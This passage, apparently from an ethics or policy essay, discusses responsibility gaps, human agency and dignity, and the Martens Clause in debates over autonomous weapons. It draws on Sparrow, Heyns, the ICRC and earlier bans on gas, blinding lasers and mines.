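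Sparrow's second and third premises depend on how autonomous the weapon is. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, drawing on a 2016 paper by Jain, defines strong autonomy as the ability to act for internal reasons and in light of one's own experience. The weapon that hit the bus has nothing like this ability, since it only compares sensor readings with a description that people gave it. Sparrow wrote that existing autonomous weapons were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. By his account, the officer who launched the weapon would probably be responsible for hitting the bus. His argument is strongest against machines that nobody had built in 2007, and an objection to simpler weapons needs a different basis.

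### Heyns's candidates

Heyns cited Sparrow in 2013 but paid more attention to how courts work. He feared that no one would be held responsible because so many people contribute to a weapon and to the decision to use it. He listed programmers, the companies that build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, and political leaders as people who might be held responsible. He cared about accountability partly because it protects civilians by deterring crimes.

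Programmers are hard to convict. Schmitt pointed out in his reply to Human Rights Watch that anyone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them, but nobody programmed this weapon to attack buses. The case against the engineers would be stronger if they had seen it confuse buses with troop carriers during tests and had hidden the results. If they reported the results, most of the responsibility would pass to whoever used the weapon despite them.

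The manufacturer might have to pay damages even if nobody there committed a crime. Under strict product liability, a company pays for harm caused by a defective product, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Heyns reported proposals to apply a similar scheme to autonomous weapons but saw several difficulties. Courts had hardly tested these laws on robots, and no single person was likely to understand how all the parts of such a weapon interact. Victims would also have to sue from abroad, often without the money to do so.

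That last difficulty could be decisive for the parents of the children on the bus. They would need a lawyer in the manufacturer's country and access to test results that the army probably keeps secret. The company could argue that the weapon was not defective, because it attacked a vehicle that fitted the signature, as the army had specified. Even if the parents won, they would receive compensation but no finding that anyone had done wrong.

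Heyns considered commanders the traditional starting point for criminal responsibility. Under command responsibility, superiors are liable for a subordinate's crime if they failed to prevent it when they knew or should have known it was planned, or if they did not punish it afterwards. Commanders already answer for human subordinates who act on their own, but Heyns questioned whether they would understand a weapon's programming well enough to deserve criminal liability. It is difficult to say what an officer "should have known" if even the engineers cannot predict how the software will classify an unfamiliar vehicle.

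The rule also fits badly because it assumes a subordinate has committed a crime. The weapon did not plan to kill children, so there was no plan for the officer to discover, and punishing the weapon would be pointless.

Schmitt avoided this problem by judging the officer's own conduct. Operators commit the war crime of indiscriminate attack if they use a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants in an area where the two are mixed. Commanders are also guilty if they order the attack, or if they learn of it later and do nothing to hold anyone accountable. If the officer knew that school buses used the road and that the weapon could not tell them from troop carriers, a court could convict under existing law.

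Suppose instead that the weapon had done well in tests, that intelligence reports said the school had closed, and that the officer had kept the search short to reduce the danger. A conviction then seems unlikely. The ICRC noted in 2018 that users may lack the knowledge or intent that criminal liability requires, or prosecutors may lack the evidence to prove it. The soldier who launched the weapon on the officer's orders would be even less likely to be convicted. Schmitt's examples all involve someone at fault, so they do not show who would be held responsible for the attack on the bus if everyone had been careful.

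This gap in criminal law also exists without autonomous weapons. A pilot who reasonably mistook the bus for a troop carrier and bombed it might escape conviction too, and the British inquiry into the Tornado shooting found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. Autonomous weapons could widen the gap if more wrongful deaths look like honest mistakes.

### Political leaders and the state

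Heyns listed political leaders without explaining how they would be liable. A minister who approved the weapon years earlier would have known nothing about this district or this bus, so prosecuting them would be difficult unless they had ignored warnings.

Moral responsibility can extend further. Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon might behave unpredictably are morally responsible for unjust harm if they decide to use it. Designers, manufacturers and operators with the same information share that responsibility. In one of his examples, which is close to the bus case, a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one and destroys it, and no human can intervene. Miller sees no gap in moral responsibility here, though he allows that there may be a gap in the law.

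Leaders who are responsible for a killing may not feel responsible. According to *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), confidence scores and approval procedures can act as a "moral car wash", so that leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own doing. The ICRC described a similar "moral buffer" among operators. The paper proposes reasserting, without prohibiting military AI, that commanders cannot give up their responsibility.

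The state is the easiest party to identify, since the weapon belonged to its armed forces and one of its officers ordered the launch. Heyns thought the law might need to emphasise state responsibility more and individual responsibility less, except where armed groups use the weapons. This could help the families, who would not have to show which engineer or officer made the mistake. But the state might still argue that it broke no rule because its officer took every feasible precaution.

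Governments sometimes pay compensation without admitting that they broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability. The agreement came more than seven years after the plane was shot down, and after Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice. Families whose government is weaker, or does not care about them, may get nothing. Compensation paid by the government also does little to make officers more careful in the future.

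### Heyns's proposed repairs

Heyns suggested several ways to close the gap but did not work them out in detail. One was to assign responsibility before anyone uses the weapon, so that investigators of the bus attack would know immediately who had agreed to answer for it. Champagne and Tonkens defended a similar arrangement in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015). In exchange for a prestigious post, a person would agree to answer for what the machine does, even if nothing else connects them to it.

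This partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the officer would have accepted the risk of blame voluntarily. It helps the families less, because an agreement can oblige someone to resign or pay but cannot make that person guilty of a mistake that someone else made, or that nobody made. The parents might reasonably see the officer as a volunteer scapegoat. The arrangement would work better if the officer also had the authority to shorten the search or refuse to launch.

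Heyns also proposed that autonomous weapons carry recording devices, and that someone review all the footage whenever a weapon kills, whatever the status of the person killed. A recording of the bus attack could show which readings matched the signature. Reviews of earlier attacks might have shown that the weapon had nearly hit other buses, in which case the officer could no longer plead ignorance. This is probably his most useful proposal, because it would reduce the problem of proof and help engineers prevent further mistakes. But its usefulness depends on who sees the footage, since few outsiders will be satisfied if an army reviews its own recordings in secret.

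Another option was to split responsibility among the candidates. Schulzke replied to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command provides the framework for deciding who is responsible. Splitting works well for damages, where the manufacturer could pay 60% and the army 40%, but less well for crimes, because several small noncriminal failures do not add up to a crime.

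Heyns said that states might have to amend the rules on command responsibility. They could, for example, make it an offence to launch an autonomous weapon without first learning what mistakes it tends to make. Courts could then punish careless officers more easily, but careful ones would still go free.

Heyns wrote that if every candidate for responsibility proved inappropriate or impractical, anyone could use the weapons with impunity, and that a weapon with this effect should be considered unethical and unlawful. He did not say this was already the case, and the solutions he listed suggest that he thought states might still avoid it. His position is therefore more cautious than Sparrow's, and it fits his request for a moratorium, which would have given states time to find out whether the solutions worked.

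### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Responsibility in the bus case is hardest to assign when everyone has been careful. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argued that an army may sometimes accept such deaths. They first rejected Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted children and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, is plainly responsible for the killings they committed. Giving dangerous tools to someone who is not quite competent to use them is negligent, like handing car keys to a learner driver and walking away. So a commander cannot escape responsibility by saying that the weapon was nearly autonomous.

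Kony wanted unjust killings, whereas the careful officer tried to prevent them. Simpson and Müller doubted that this difference distorts the comparison, because people are also responsible for the results of their negligence. But the careful officer was not negligent, so they turned to engineering to address that case.

Engineers build a bridge to a required standard of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its "tolerance level". If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if the heaviest rain in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that people needed elsewhere.

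They would treat weapons the same way. Public authorities would decide how reliable a weapon must be, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only within set limits. Whoever failed to do so would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their jobs and the weapon still killed civilians, nobody would be to blame, though someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company might to a patient who suffers a rare side effect.

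Simpson and Müller set two conditions for accepting these deaths. Autonomous weapons must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technologically feasible. If an all-human force would wrongly kill 10 in every 100,000 civilians during a campaign, and a force with autonomous weapons would kill 6, the weapons would meet the first condition. But if having an operator look at each vehicle before the strike could reduce the figure to 3, the weapons would seem to fail the second. Simpson and Müller did not draw this conclusion, but their standard appears to favour human approval wherever there is time for it and the communications link works.

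The comparison to a bridge is also imperfect because people who cross a bridge benefit from it and accept a small risk, while the children on the bus had no say in the army's plans. Simpson and Müller replied that civilians benefit too if the alternative is a more dangerous human force. They compared these civilians to villagers living below a dam, who face a new risk that it will collapse but a smaller overall risk of drowning.

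This reply depends on figures that an army may not have, since machine learning makes error rates hard to estimate. It also assumes that the army would have fought even without the weapon. Simpson and Müller acknowledged that the weapons might make governments too willing to go to war, and called this objection serious. If the army entered the district only because it had the weapon, the children would have been safer without it.

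Another connection between the careful officer and the deaths is that the officer controlled whether the weapon put any vehicle in the district at risk, though not whether it hit this particular bus. People often have to answer for the risks they create. A pilot who flies low over a village in fog must explain that decision if the aircraft crashes, even if there was a good reason for it. The officer would likewise owe the families an explanation, and perhaps an apology, without necessarily deserving blame.

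Sparrow could object that being responsible for a risk is less than being responsible for a death. If foreseeing a possible accident is enough to make officers responsible for it, they are responsible for nearly every accident in war, which makes the idea of responsibility less useful. The argument about risk still weakens his third premise, because it shows that officers can be responsible for something even if they did not control the particular strike.

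Scholars who reject the gap disagree about what states should do about the weapons. Simpson and Müller concluded that governments should regulate them rather than ban them. Miller also denies a moral gap, but would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop. Sparrow later argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics had acknowledged. He still concluded that states should prohibit the weapons, because using them fails to respect the humanity of enemies.

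### Why a cause is not a justification

The ICRC invited Sparrow and other experts to discuss the ethics of autonomous weapons in August 2017. In its report the following year, the ICRC accepted that an army can hold accountable the person who authorises a weapon's activation, or the programmers and manufacturers if the weapon malfunctions. But it said that this deals with legal responsibility only "to some extent", and that moral responsibility requires more than identifying someone to hold accountable.

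The ICRC argued that a match with a target signature explains what caused an attack but does not justify it. Even when the targets are enemy combatants, whom soldiers may lawfully kill, it said there may be no ethical reason for attacking those particular people in those circumstances. The ICRC held that giving reasons establishes moral responsibility and makes people feel justly treated.

In the bus case, investigators could tell the parents that the cause of the attack was that the vehicle's length, height and engine heat matched those of a target. The officer could add that the tests had gone well and the school had seemed closed, which might be a good excuse. Neither would be a justification, because there was none for attacking a bus full of children.

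A pilot who bombed the bus by mistake would have no justification either, but would have believed that this vehicle was carrying troops. Investigators could ask where that belief came from and whether it was reasonable. With the autonomous weapon, nobody had a belief about this particular vehicle, because the officer believed only that vehicles of this description in this district would be troop carriers.

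Defenders of the weapons can argue that a general belief is enough. An artillery officer who shells a trench cannot give a separate reason for each soldier's death, and few people think this makes artillery immoral. If the ICRC's argument depended on having a reason for each death, it would also rule out much ordinary warfare. The ICRC could answer that the artillery officer chose that trench at that moment and can say why, while the officer using the autonomous weapon chose only a target description, a district and a three-hour period.

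The difference is a matter of degree, so the strength of the ICRC's argument depends on how the military uses the weapon. If a ship's gun destroys a missile over empty sea, the crew can justify the shot by saying that anything approaching that fast is almost certainly an attack. Such a general reason is much less convincing for attacking a vehicle on a public road, and would be weaker still for attacking a person on foot.

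## Human agency and dignity in the decision to kill

Many people would object to letting an autonomous weapon kill enemy soldiers even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier, never attacked anyone who was surrendering or wounded, and always did what its user expected. They would still object if an officer had also agreed to answer for whatever it did. Nobody has built such a weapon, but the hypothetical case sets aside most of the objections about the laws of war, predictability and accountability.

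Heyns asked in 2013 whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obey the laws of war and save lives on average. He called this "an overriding consideration" because, if the answer is yes, no level of technical competence could justify using the weapons. He put this conditionally but left little doubt about his own view. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) separated "can they do it?" from "should they do it?" and firmly answered no to the second for weapons without meaningful human control.

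His answer combines two arguments that are easy to confuse. The agency argument concerns what attackers must do before they kill, and the dignity argument concerns what they owe the person they kill. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) describes a report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation that made much the same distinction between the attacker's duties and the target's rights.

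### The agency argument

The agency argument has these steps:

1. A killing in war is permissible only if a human has decided on that attack after considering the circumstances.
2. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon decides only that it may attack whatever fits a description, within a certain area and time.
3. When the weapon later attacks a person, no human has decided on that attack.
4. The killing is therefore impermissible, even if the person was a lawful target.

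Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped to found the campaign group ICRAC, gave the first premise a legal basis in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012). He argued that the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. These rules and the human rights to life and due process create, in his view, a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force on its own. A human must first determine that the force is morally and legally legitimate, "in each and every case". The duty would bind police forces as well as armies.

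Asaro's reason, in Sharkey's summary, is that the laws of war need interpretation in a way the rules of chess do not. For example, ICRC guidance treats civilians as taking part in the fighting only if their actions cross a threshold of harm, cause that harm directly and are meant to support one side against the other. Somebody has to decide whether a man digging a hole beside a road meets these criteria. But the imagined perfect weapon would interpret the guidance as well as any lawyer, so to object to it Asaro has to claim that a human must make the decision even if a machine would reach the same one.

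Heyns defended this stronger claim. He argued that people have no authority to use force without applying their minds, so they cannot delegate that authority to a machine. He concluded that deaths resulting from a machine's decision are arbitrary and violate the right to life. He compared autonomous weapons with computers that act as judges. Even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a human judge's, he wrote, people would not let the computer impose the death penalty. He also compared autonomous weapons with mandatory death sentences, which many regard as a violation of the right to life because the legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die.

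A target signature resembles a mandatory sentence in that people choose the criteria before they know whom the criteria will fit. But a judge's duties to a defendant are a poor guide to how soldiers should treat an enemy. A court has the defendant present and time to consider the case, while decisions in war, as Heyns acknowledged, are responses to an emergency. The laws of war also let soldiers attack enemy combatants simply because they are enemy combatants, without considering what each one has done.

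The legal version is also weak because no treaty states the requirement. In 2013 Heyns cited a Hague Convention rule that combatants must "be commanded by a person". The full phrase in the 1907 regulations is "a person responsible for his subordinates", and it is one of the conditions under which militias count as lawful fighters. It does not specify who must choose targets. The people who drafted the laws of war assumed that humans would do the fighting, but that does not show that they would have prohibited machines from doing it. Asaro wanted a new treaty to make the duty explicit, and a state could support such a treaty even if it rejected his reading of existing law.

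Supporters of the agency argument also disagree about how specific the human decision must be. Asaro wanted a human determination in every case. Heyns required human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before each release of force. The ICRC wanted a direct connection between the user's reasons for activating the weapon and the resulting attack, and said it was not enough that humans had developed, deployed and activated the weapon. It left open how close the connection must be. Under Heyns's looser requirement, an officer may have deliberated enough before sending a weapon against a trench full of enemy soldiers for five minutes, but probably not before sending it to search a province for a week.

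### The dignity argument

The dignity argument starts from the person who dies:

1. Every person has a claim to be treated as a person and not as an object, including enemies whom soldiers may lawfully kill.
2. An attack respects that claim only if someone recognises its targets as people and could choose to spare them.
3. An autonomous weapon attacks because sensor readings match a signature. It does not recognise anyone as a person, and nobody else considers whether to spare the target.
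4. The attack therefore violates the target's dignity, however accurate it is.

In *Targeting people* (2019), Article 36 called for a prohibition on targeting people with autonomous weapons, but did not think this would be enough on its own. In a 2016 speech to diplomats, which the ICRC quotes, Heyns said that the targets "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

Heyns added that people facing an autonomous weapon cannot even hope that the enemy will take pity on them. He admitted that most targets in modern war have no real chance to appeal for mercy, but thought that removing the possibility altogether would damage something people need and make the world "a bleaker place". Another of his concerns, which fits better with the agency argument, was that the weapons would affect the dignity of people on the side using them, because they would lose the chance to make a moral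 choice and take responsibility for it.

The agency and dignity arguments can lead to different conclusions about the same killing. A sniper who studies each enemy for an hour before shooting, but thinks of them all as vermin, has made a human decision about every attack. There is no objection to these killings on grounds of agency, but there might be one on grounds of dignity.

### The power to spare a lawful target

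An autonomous weapon attacks when it encounters something that matches its signature for an enemy combatant. The ICRC pointed out that a person controlling a weapon in the same situation may still hold fire for ethical reasons, even though the target is lawful. Heyns described two barriers that protect people in war. The first is that an attack has to be legal. The second, which autonomous weapons remove, is that a human being has to consider the attack necessary and warranted in that particular case.

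Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came across a damaged Allied B-17 bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have been lawful and qualified him for a Knight's Cross, a high military decoration. Instead, he escorted it to safety so that other German aircraft would not attack it.

Heyns himself called the case extraordinary, and it does not show how often soldiers spare lawful targets. Programmers could also make a weapon more restrained than the law requires. Wood's cautious weapon would let lookouts and suppliers go, and over a whole war it might spare more lawful targets than soldiers do out of mercy. If the number of people spared is what matters, such a weapon could be an improvement. But the dignity argument depends on the difference between a general policy of restraint that people set beforehand and Stigler's response to the crew in front of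 him.

The ICRC holds that even against lawful targets, the law permits only as much force as a legitimate military purpose requires. A soldier who holds fire because killing would achieve nothing may therefore be following a legal duty rather than showing mercy. If so, using a weapon that could not judge whether a killing was necessary would raise a legal problem as well as an ethical one.

### Why the concern covers enemy soldiers

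The arguments about distinction and proportionality mainly concern civilians, but those about agency and dignity also cover enemy soldiers who are fighting. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) acknowledges that this seems puzzling, since combatants are liable to be killed at any time, but argues that their right to life in war is a right not to be killed arbitrarily, unaccountably or inhumanely. It also suggests that dignity may be more basic than the right to life, which people can forfeit more easily.

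Existing law partly supports the argument that dignity requires a human decision to kill. States have banned blinding lasers and chemical weapons, which shows that soldiers are owed some decency in how an enemy attacks them, even though the enemy may lawfully kill them. However, those bans were largely about suffering, and a missile from an autonomous weapon need not hurt more than the same missile from a crewed aircraft. The bans therefore don't show that soldiers are entitled to have a human decide whether to kill them.

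Campaigners also have a practical reason to talk about combatants. According to *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an argument based only on protecting civilians suggests that autonomous attacks on soldiers are acceptable as long as no civilian gets hurt. That argument is also vulnerable to "technological fixes", since better sensors might one day prevent civilian harm, while an objection based on who makes the decision to kill would remain.

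The ICRC thought the dignity argument was particularly relevant to how combatants treat each other, but it also applied the argument to civilians near a lawful target. These civilians may die as a side effect of an attack that no human specifically chose to make.

### Testing both arguments on hard cases

An artillery officer hears from scouts that enemy soldiers are hiding in a wood, and shells it. The officer sees none of them, and they cannot surrender to a shell. The agency argument allows this because the officer decided on this attack. The dignity argument can allow it too, since the officer knows people are in the wood and could leave them alone. But then it should also allow the officer to send an autonomous weapon into the same wood for ten minutes. Supporters of both arguments can therefore accept ordinary shelling, provided they also accept some brief, local uses of autonomous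 weapons.

A mine is harder to reconcile with either argument, because nobody decides to attack the person who steps on it or recognises that person as human before it explodes. Someone who accepts either argument should therefore reject anti-personnel mines, as most states have. The same reasoning seems to apply to anti-vehicle mines, which also kill people but which the 1997 treaty did not ban. The arguments are still consistent, but they rule out more than many governments have accepted. Sparrow noted that comparing autonomous weapons with mines may just make people more uncomfortable with mines.

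A cruel soldier might kill only lawful targets but hate them and enjoy their fear. An impartial machine would kill the same people instantly and without hatred. The agency argument favours the soldier, which is uncomfortable. The dignity argument does not clearly favour either, because the soldier recognises the victims as people but may enjoy killing them partly for that reason. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that precise weapons that kill at once might offend dignity less than older weapons that left people to die slowly. If autonomous weapons made killing more humane in this sense, they might even be preferable.

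A supporter of human control can reply that a human decision is necessary for a respectful killing but not sufficient. The cruel soldier also wrongs his victims, and an army can discipline or replace such soldiers. This reasonably defends a general rule requiring human control, but it does not show that the machine's victims each suffer a greater wrong than the soldier's. Most people forced to choose between the two deaths would probably prefer to be killed by the machine.

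Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, asks why a machine's decision to kill should violate dignity, and frames the problem as violence by something that is not conscious against someone who is. This framing captures what seems chilling about the machine, which kills people without being aware of them. But bullets and shells are not conscious either, so the objection must be that no conscious person decides on the attack. The dignity argument therefore depends on the agency argument.

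### A weapon that halves civilian deaths

Suppose that an army's soldiers would kill 1,000 civilians during a war, and that autonomous weapons would reduce that number to 500. If Heyns's objection overrides everything else, the army must not use them, even though 500 more civilians would die without them.

Heyns recognised this as a serious dilemma. He replied that human rights law prohibits torture even if it would save lives, and limits mass surveillance even if more of it would stop some attacks. He also cited a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the defence minister authorise shooting down a hijacked airliner, partly because doing so would violate the dignity of the people on board. According to Heyns, the right to life protects a "dignified life" and not just biological survival, so the number of lives saved cannot settle the matter.

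These comparisons show that saving lives does not justify everything, but they fit autonomous weapons imperfectly. The passengers on the airliner were innocent, and the law would have allowed the state to kill them deliberately. The people whose dignity Heyns wanted to protect include enemy soldiers whom the army will lawfully attack whether a human or a machine chooses the moment. Torture adds a terrible harm that the prisoner would not otherwise suffer. It is much less clear that being killed by a machine rather than a human harms a soldier enough to outweigh the lives of 500 civilians.

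Heyns denied that the conflict was simply between civilians' lives and soldiers' dignity. Autonomous weapons would still make mistakes, and nobody might be accountable for them, which would affect civilians' rights too. He also worried that in the long term, people might have less incentive to prevent wars if machines did the killing. People who have had to kill, or to order killing, pass on what they have learned about war to their children, and he thought this was one reason leaders founded the United Nations after two world wars. Heyns was therefore arguing partly from consequences as well as from principle, and although his prediction may be true, nobody has evidence for it.

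The ICRC replied that claims about fewer civilian deaths depend on the context and lack supporting evidence, whereas the loss of dignity is a concern in every context. That is a good answer to a government that merely promises better results, but it does not work for the imagined war, where the 500 lives saved are assumed.

Sparrow questioned whether soldiers' record is the right standard. If one unit wrongly kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it cannot excuse itself by saying that other units kill three. In his view, armies owe it to civilians not to attack them, so doing better than average is not enough. This makes sense as a reply to someone who has done wrong, but a government choosing between two forces that will both make mistakes has a reason to choose the one that will make fewer.

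Supporters of the weapons might add that civilians in the war zone would choose the safer force. Sparrow answered that such consent means little, because people are choosing between two dangers that an army has imposed on them. He is right that their choice would not make the attack legitimate, but it would still show which danger they would rather face.

The dilemma arises less often than it first seems. Heyns thought that people could potentially keep meaningful control over a weapon that enters a building and attacks only a commander whom a human has identified, though states might have to give up even this weapon if the danger of misuse in other situations was significant. If states kept it, an army could use it to gain much of the benefit of precision. An army could also have a human operator approve each strike. Saving lives conflicts with principle only where human control itself leads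 to more deaths, for example because the enemy is jamming the radio link. In those cases, Heyns's arguments support a strong presumption against autonomous weapons, but they do not show that the presumption holds however many civilians would die.

### Whether dignity is too vague

Several philosophers share some of these worries but think "dignity" is the wrong word for them. The main critic is Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* According to Sharkey, Birnbacher objects to using the term for the whole of morality, or simply to express revulsion. He thinks dignity belongs to individuals and not to the human species, and consists of a few basic rights, including rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be treated merely as a means to other people's ends.

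Birnbacher concluded that autonomous weapons mainly threaten the dignity of civilians, who usually cannot leave the war zone. Living under unpredictable machines might cause them such dread that it violated their dignity, much as torture does. But remotely piloted drones and missiles can cause the same dread. He was less concerned about soldiers, because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. But conscripts often cannot opt out, and accepting the risk of death does not mean accepting every way of being killed.

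Writing on the ICRC's blog in 2018, Pop similarly complained that critics of the weapons seldom explain what they mean by dignity. According to Sharkey, Pop considered two meanings. If dignity is the value people have because they can make their own choices, anything that harms them interferes with it, including an ordinary rifle. If it is instead a noble rank that everyone now shares, being killed by something of lower rank, such as a machine, might be an insult. Pop noted that campaigners do not make this argument.

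Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, argues that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question, so critics need independent evidence for it. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, critics would succeed only by finding a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always incompatible with human dignity. The paper reports that they have struggled to agree on one.

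The most obvious dignity objections to autonomous weapons also apply to other weapons. Bombs also give their victims no chance to plead for mercy, and missile crews often do not know whom they are about to kill. The strongest objection is that no human decides on the particular attack. This may be true only of autonomous weapons under the ICRC's broad definition, which includes mines. But the two sides dispute whether the lack of such a decision always violates dignity, so critics cannot just assume that it does.

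The test may also be too strict, because a method of killing can be degrading even if others are too. If bombs offend dignity, that would not excuse autonomous weapons. Sharkey takes roughly this view. She concludes that the weapons do violate human dignity, but not uniquely, and that people disagree too much about what dignity means for the case to rest on it alone. She finds it more convincing to argue that machines cannot understand situations well enough to obey the laws of war, and she doubts that they ever will. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* instead puts dignity first, because that argument does not depend on what machines can do. Sharkey's preferred argument is easier to test, but it would not apply to the imagined perfect weapon.

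### Respect and convention

Sparrow examined how much of the dignity argument holds up against these objections. He began with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in the 1970s that people must treat each other as persons even in war. On this view, a soldier can fight an enemy and still respect the enemy's humanity, because the attack is something one person does to another. If a robot chooses the target, that relationship seems to be missing, and in a sense nobody has decided whether the target should live or die.

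This objection is powerful if the robot is doing the killing, but Sparrow doubted that a machine could be a killer in the relevant sense unless it was a moral agent, and the weapons under development in laboratories seemed unlikely to qualify. If the robot is only a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and the relationship is between that officer and the people who die. The officer does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow added that the more supporters of the weapons praise a robot's ability to make complex decisions by itself, the harder it is to regard the robot as a mere tool that carries out its user's intentions.

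Sparrow thought a weaker argument holds even if the robot is a tool. What counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead soldier no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Societies may disagree about which treatment of a corpse is disrespectful, but the duty to respect the dead varies much less. In the same way, he argued, sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin because most people now understand it that way.

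Defenders of the weapons reply that a victim dies in the same way whether a missile comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. Sparrow answered that the officer's weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile it carries, so choosing a robot can express disrespect even if the wound is identical. His example of the corpse doesn't depend on physical suffering either.

Sparrow admitted that the surviving argument is much weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but thought it strong enough to justify a treaty. Its main weakness is that conventions change. If people became as used to autonomous weapons as they are to guided missiles, launching one might no longer express contempt. His evidence for the present convention was a public opinion survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill people, which he took to be mainly about respect. His case for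 a treaty therefore depends on whether people object for that reason.

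## The Martens Clause, earlier weapons bans and public opinion

The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Public revulsion does not by itself make a weapon unlawful, but opponents of autonomous weapons have used the clause to connect their ethical objections to the law. The ICRC discussed the clause near the start of its 2018 report, before turning to agency and dignity.

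### A compromise from 1899

The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a professor who represented Russia at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Ticehurst (1997) recounts in *The Martens clause and the laws of armed conflict* that the delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms. Martens proposed a declaration that, until states wrote a more complete code, people would remain protected by principles drawn from custom, the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience. So the clause began as a way to conclude a treaty without settling this dispute, which was not about weapons.

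Later treaties, including the 1949 Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, repeated the Martens Clause. The Protocol's version covers civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty addresses. Meron (2000) notes in *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience* that the Nuremberg judgments relied on the clause. For the ICRC, the clause means that nobody may assume a weapon is permitted just because no treaty prohibits it, but this does not settle whether the weapon is forbidden.

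Lawyers disagree about how much further the clause goes. Sparrow described three interpretations in *Ethics as a source of law* (2017), a post on an ICRC blog. They lead to different results for a weapon that attacks soldiers who match a target signature and breaks no specific rule:

- Powerful states usually prefer a narrow interpretation, on which the clause only confirms that customary law still applies. Since no custom prohibits this weapon, the clause adds nothing.
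- On a moderate interpretation, the clause helps lawyers interpret existing treaties. They might argue, for example, that the duty to take precautions requires a person to check each attack, but they could not use the clause alone to ban the weapon.
- On a broad interpretation, which human rights organisations often prefer, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right. If the public conscience rejects the weapon, it is already illegal.

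The narrow interpretation fits the text poorly, because the clause lists humanity and public conscience separately from custom. The broad interpretation fits better but is hard to apply, because there is no agreed method for determining what the public conscience dictates. It could also bind a government to a rule it never accepted, based on other people's moral feelings.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology. Even so, the judges could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The clause did not settle the matter even for weapons whose effects were well known from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so a court is unlikely to prohibit autonomous weapons based on the clause alone.

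Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons would violate the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, and that states should therefore adopt a pre-emptive ban. If the Martens Clause already prohibited the weapons, a new treaty would only confirm the prohibition. The recommendation therefore makes more sense if the organisation did not expect the clause alone to stop a determined government.

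The ICRC took no side in the debate over whether the Martens Clause is a binding test of a weapon's legality or an ethical guideline. It argued that in either case, moral concern has led states to negotiate new treaties. This gives ethics a more modest role in law than a binding test would, because a moral objection becomes binding only when states agree to a rule. The ICRC's most recent example was the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which calls their use "abhorrent" to humanity and public conscience. Although 122 states adopted the treaty, no nuclear-armed state has joined, so it does not bind the countries that own the weapons.

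### Gas, lasers and mines

The ICRC's main precedents were the bans on poison gas, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. States banned gas and mines after seeing their effects, but banned blinding lasers largely in advance.

At the 1899 conference, some states promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which are not projectiles. In 1918, after three years of gas attacks in the First World War, the ICRC appealed to governments to give up these "barbaric weapons". States banned the use of chemical weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The 1899 promise is an awkward precedent for banning a weapon before it exists, because drafters have to guess what form the weapon will take.

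Campaigners for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines could cite the weapon's observed effects instead of predicting them. They had medical evidence, testimony from survivors, and support from military veterans and religious figures.

Blinding lasers are the best precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons, because states prohibited them in 1995 before armies had used them widely. But several things made that ban easier. Doctors could predict how a laser would injure an eye without evidence from the battlefield. The protocol prohibits only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep the ones they used to measure distances and guide bombs. According to the ICRC, military officers' concern about the risk to their own soldiers was critical to achieving the ban.

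None of this applies as clearly to autonomous weapons. Experts disagree about how many civilians these weapons would kill or save, and much of the software also has other uses. Armies have reason to fear an enemy's autonomous weapons, but they also expect their own to keep soldiers out of danger.

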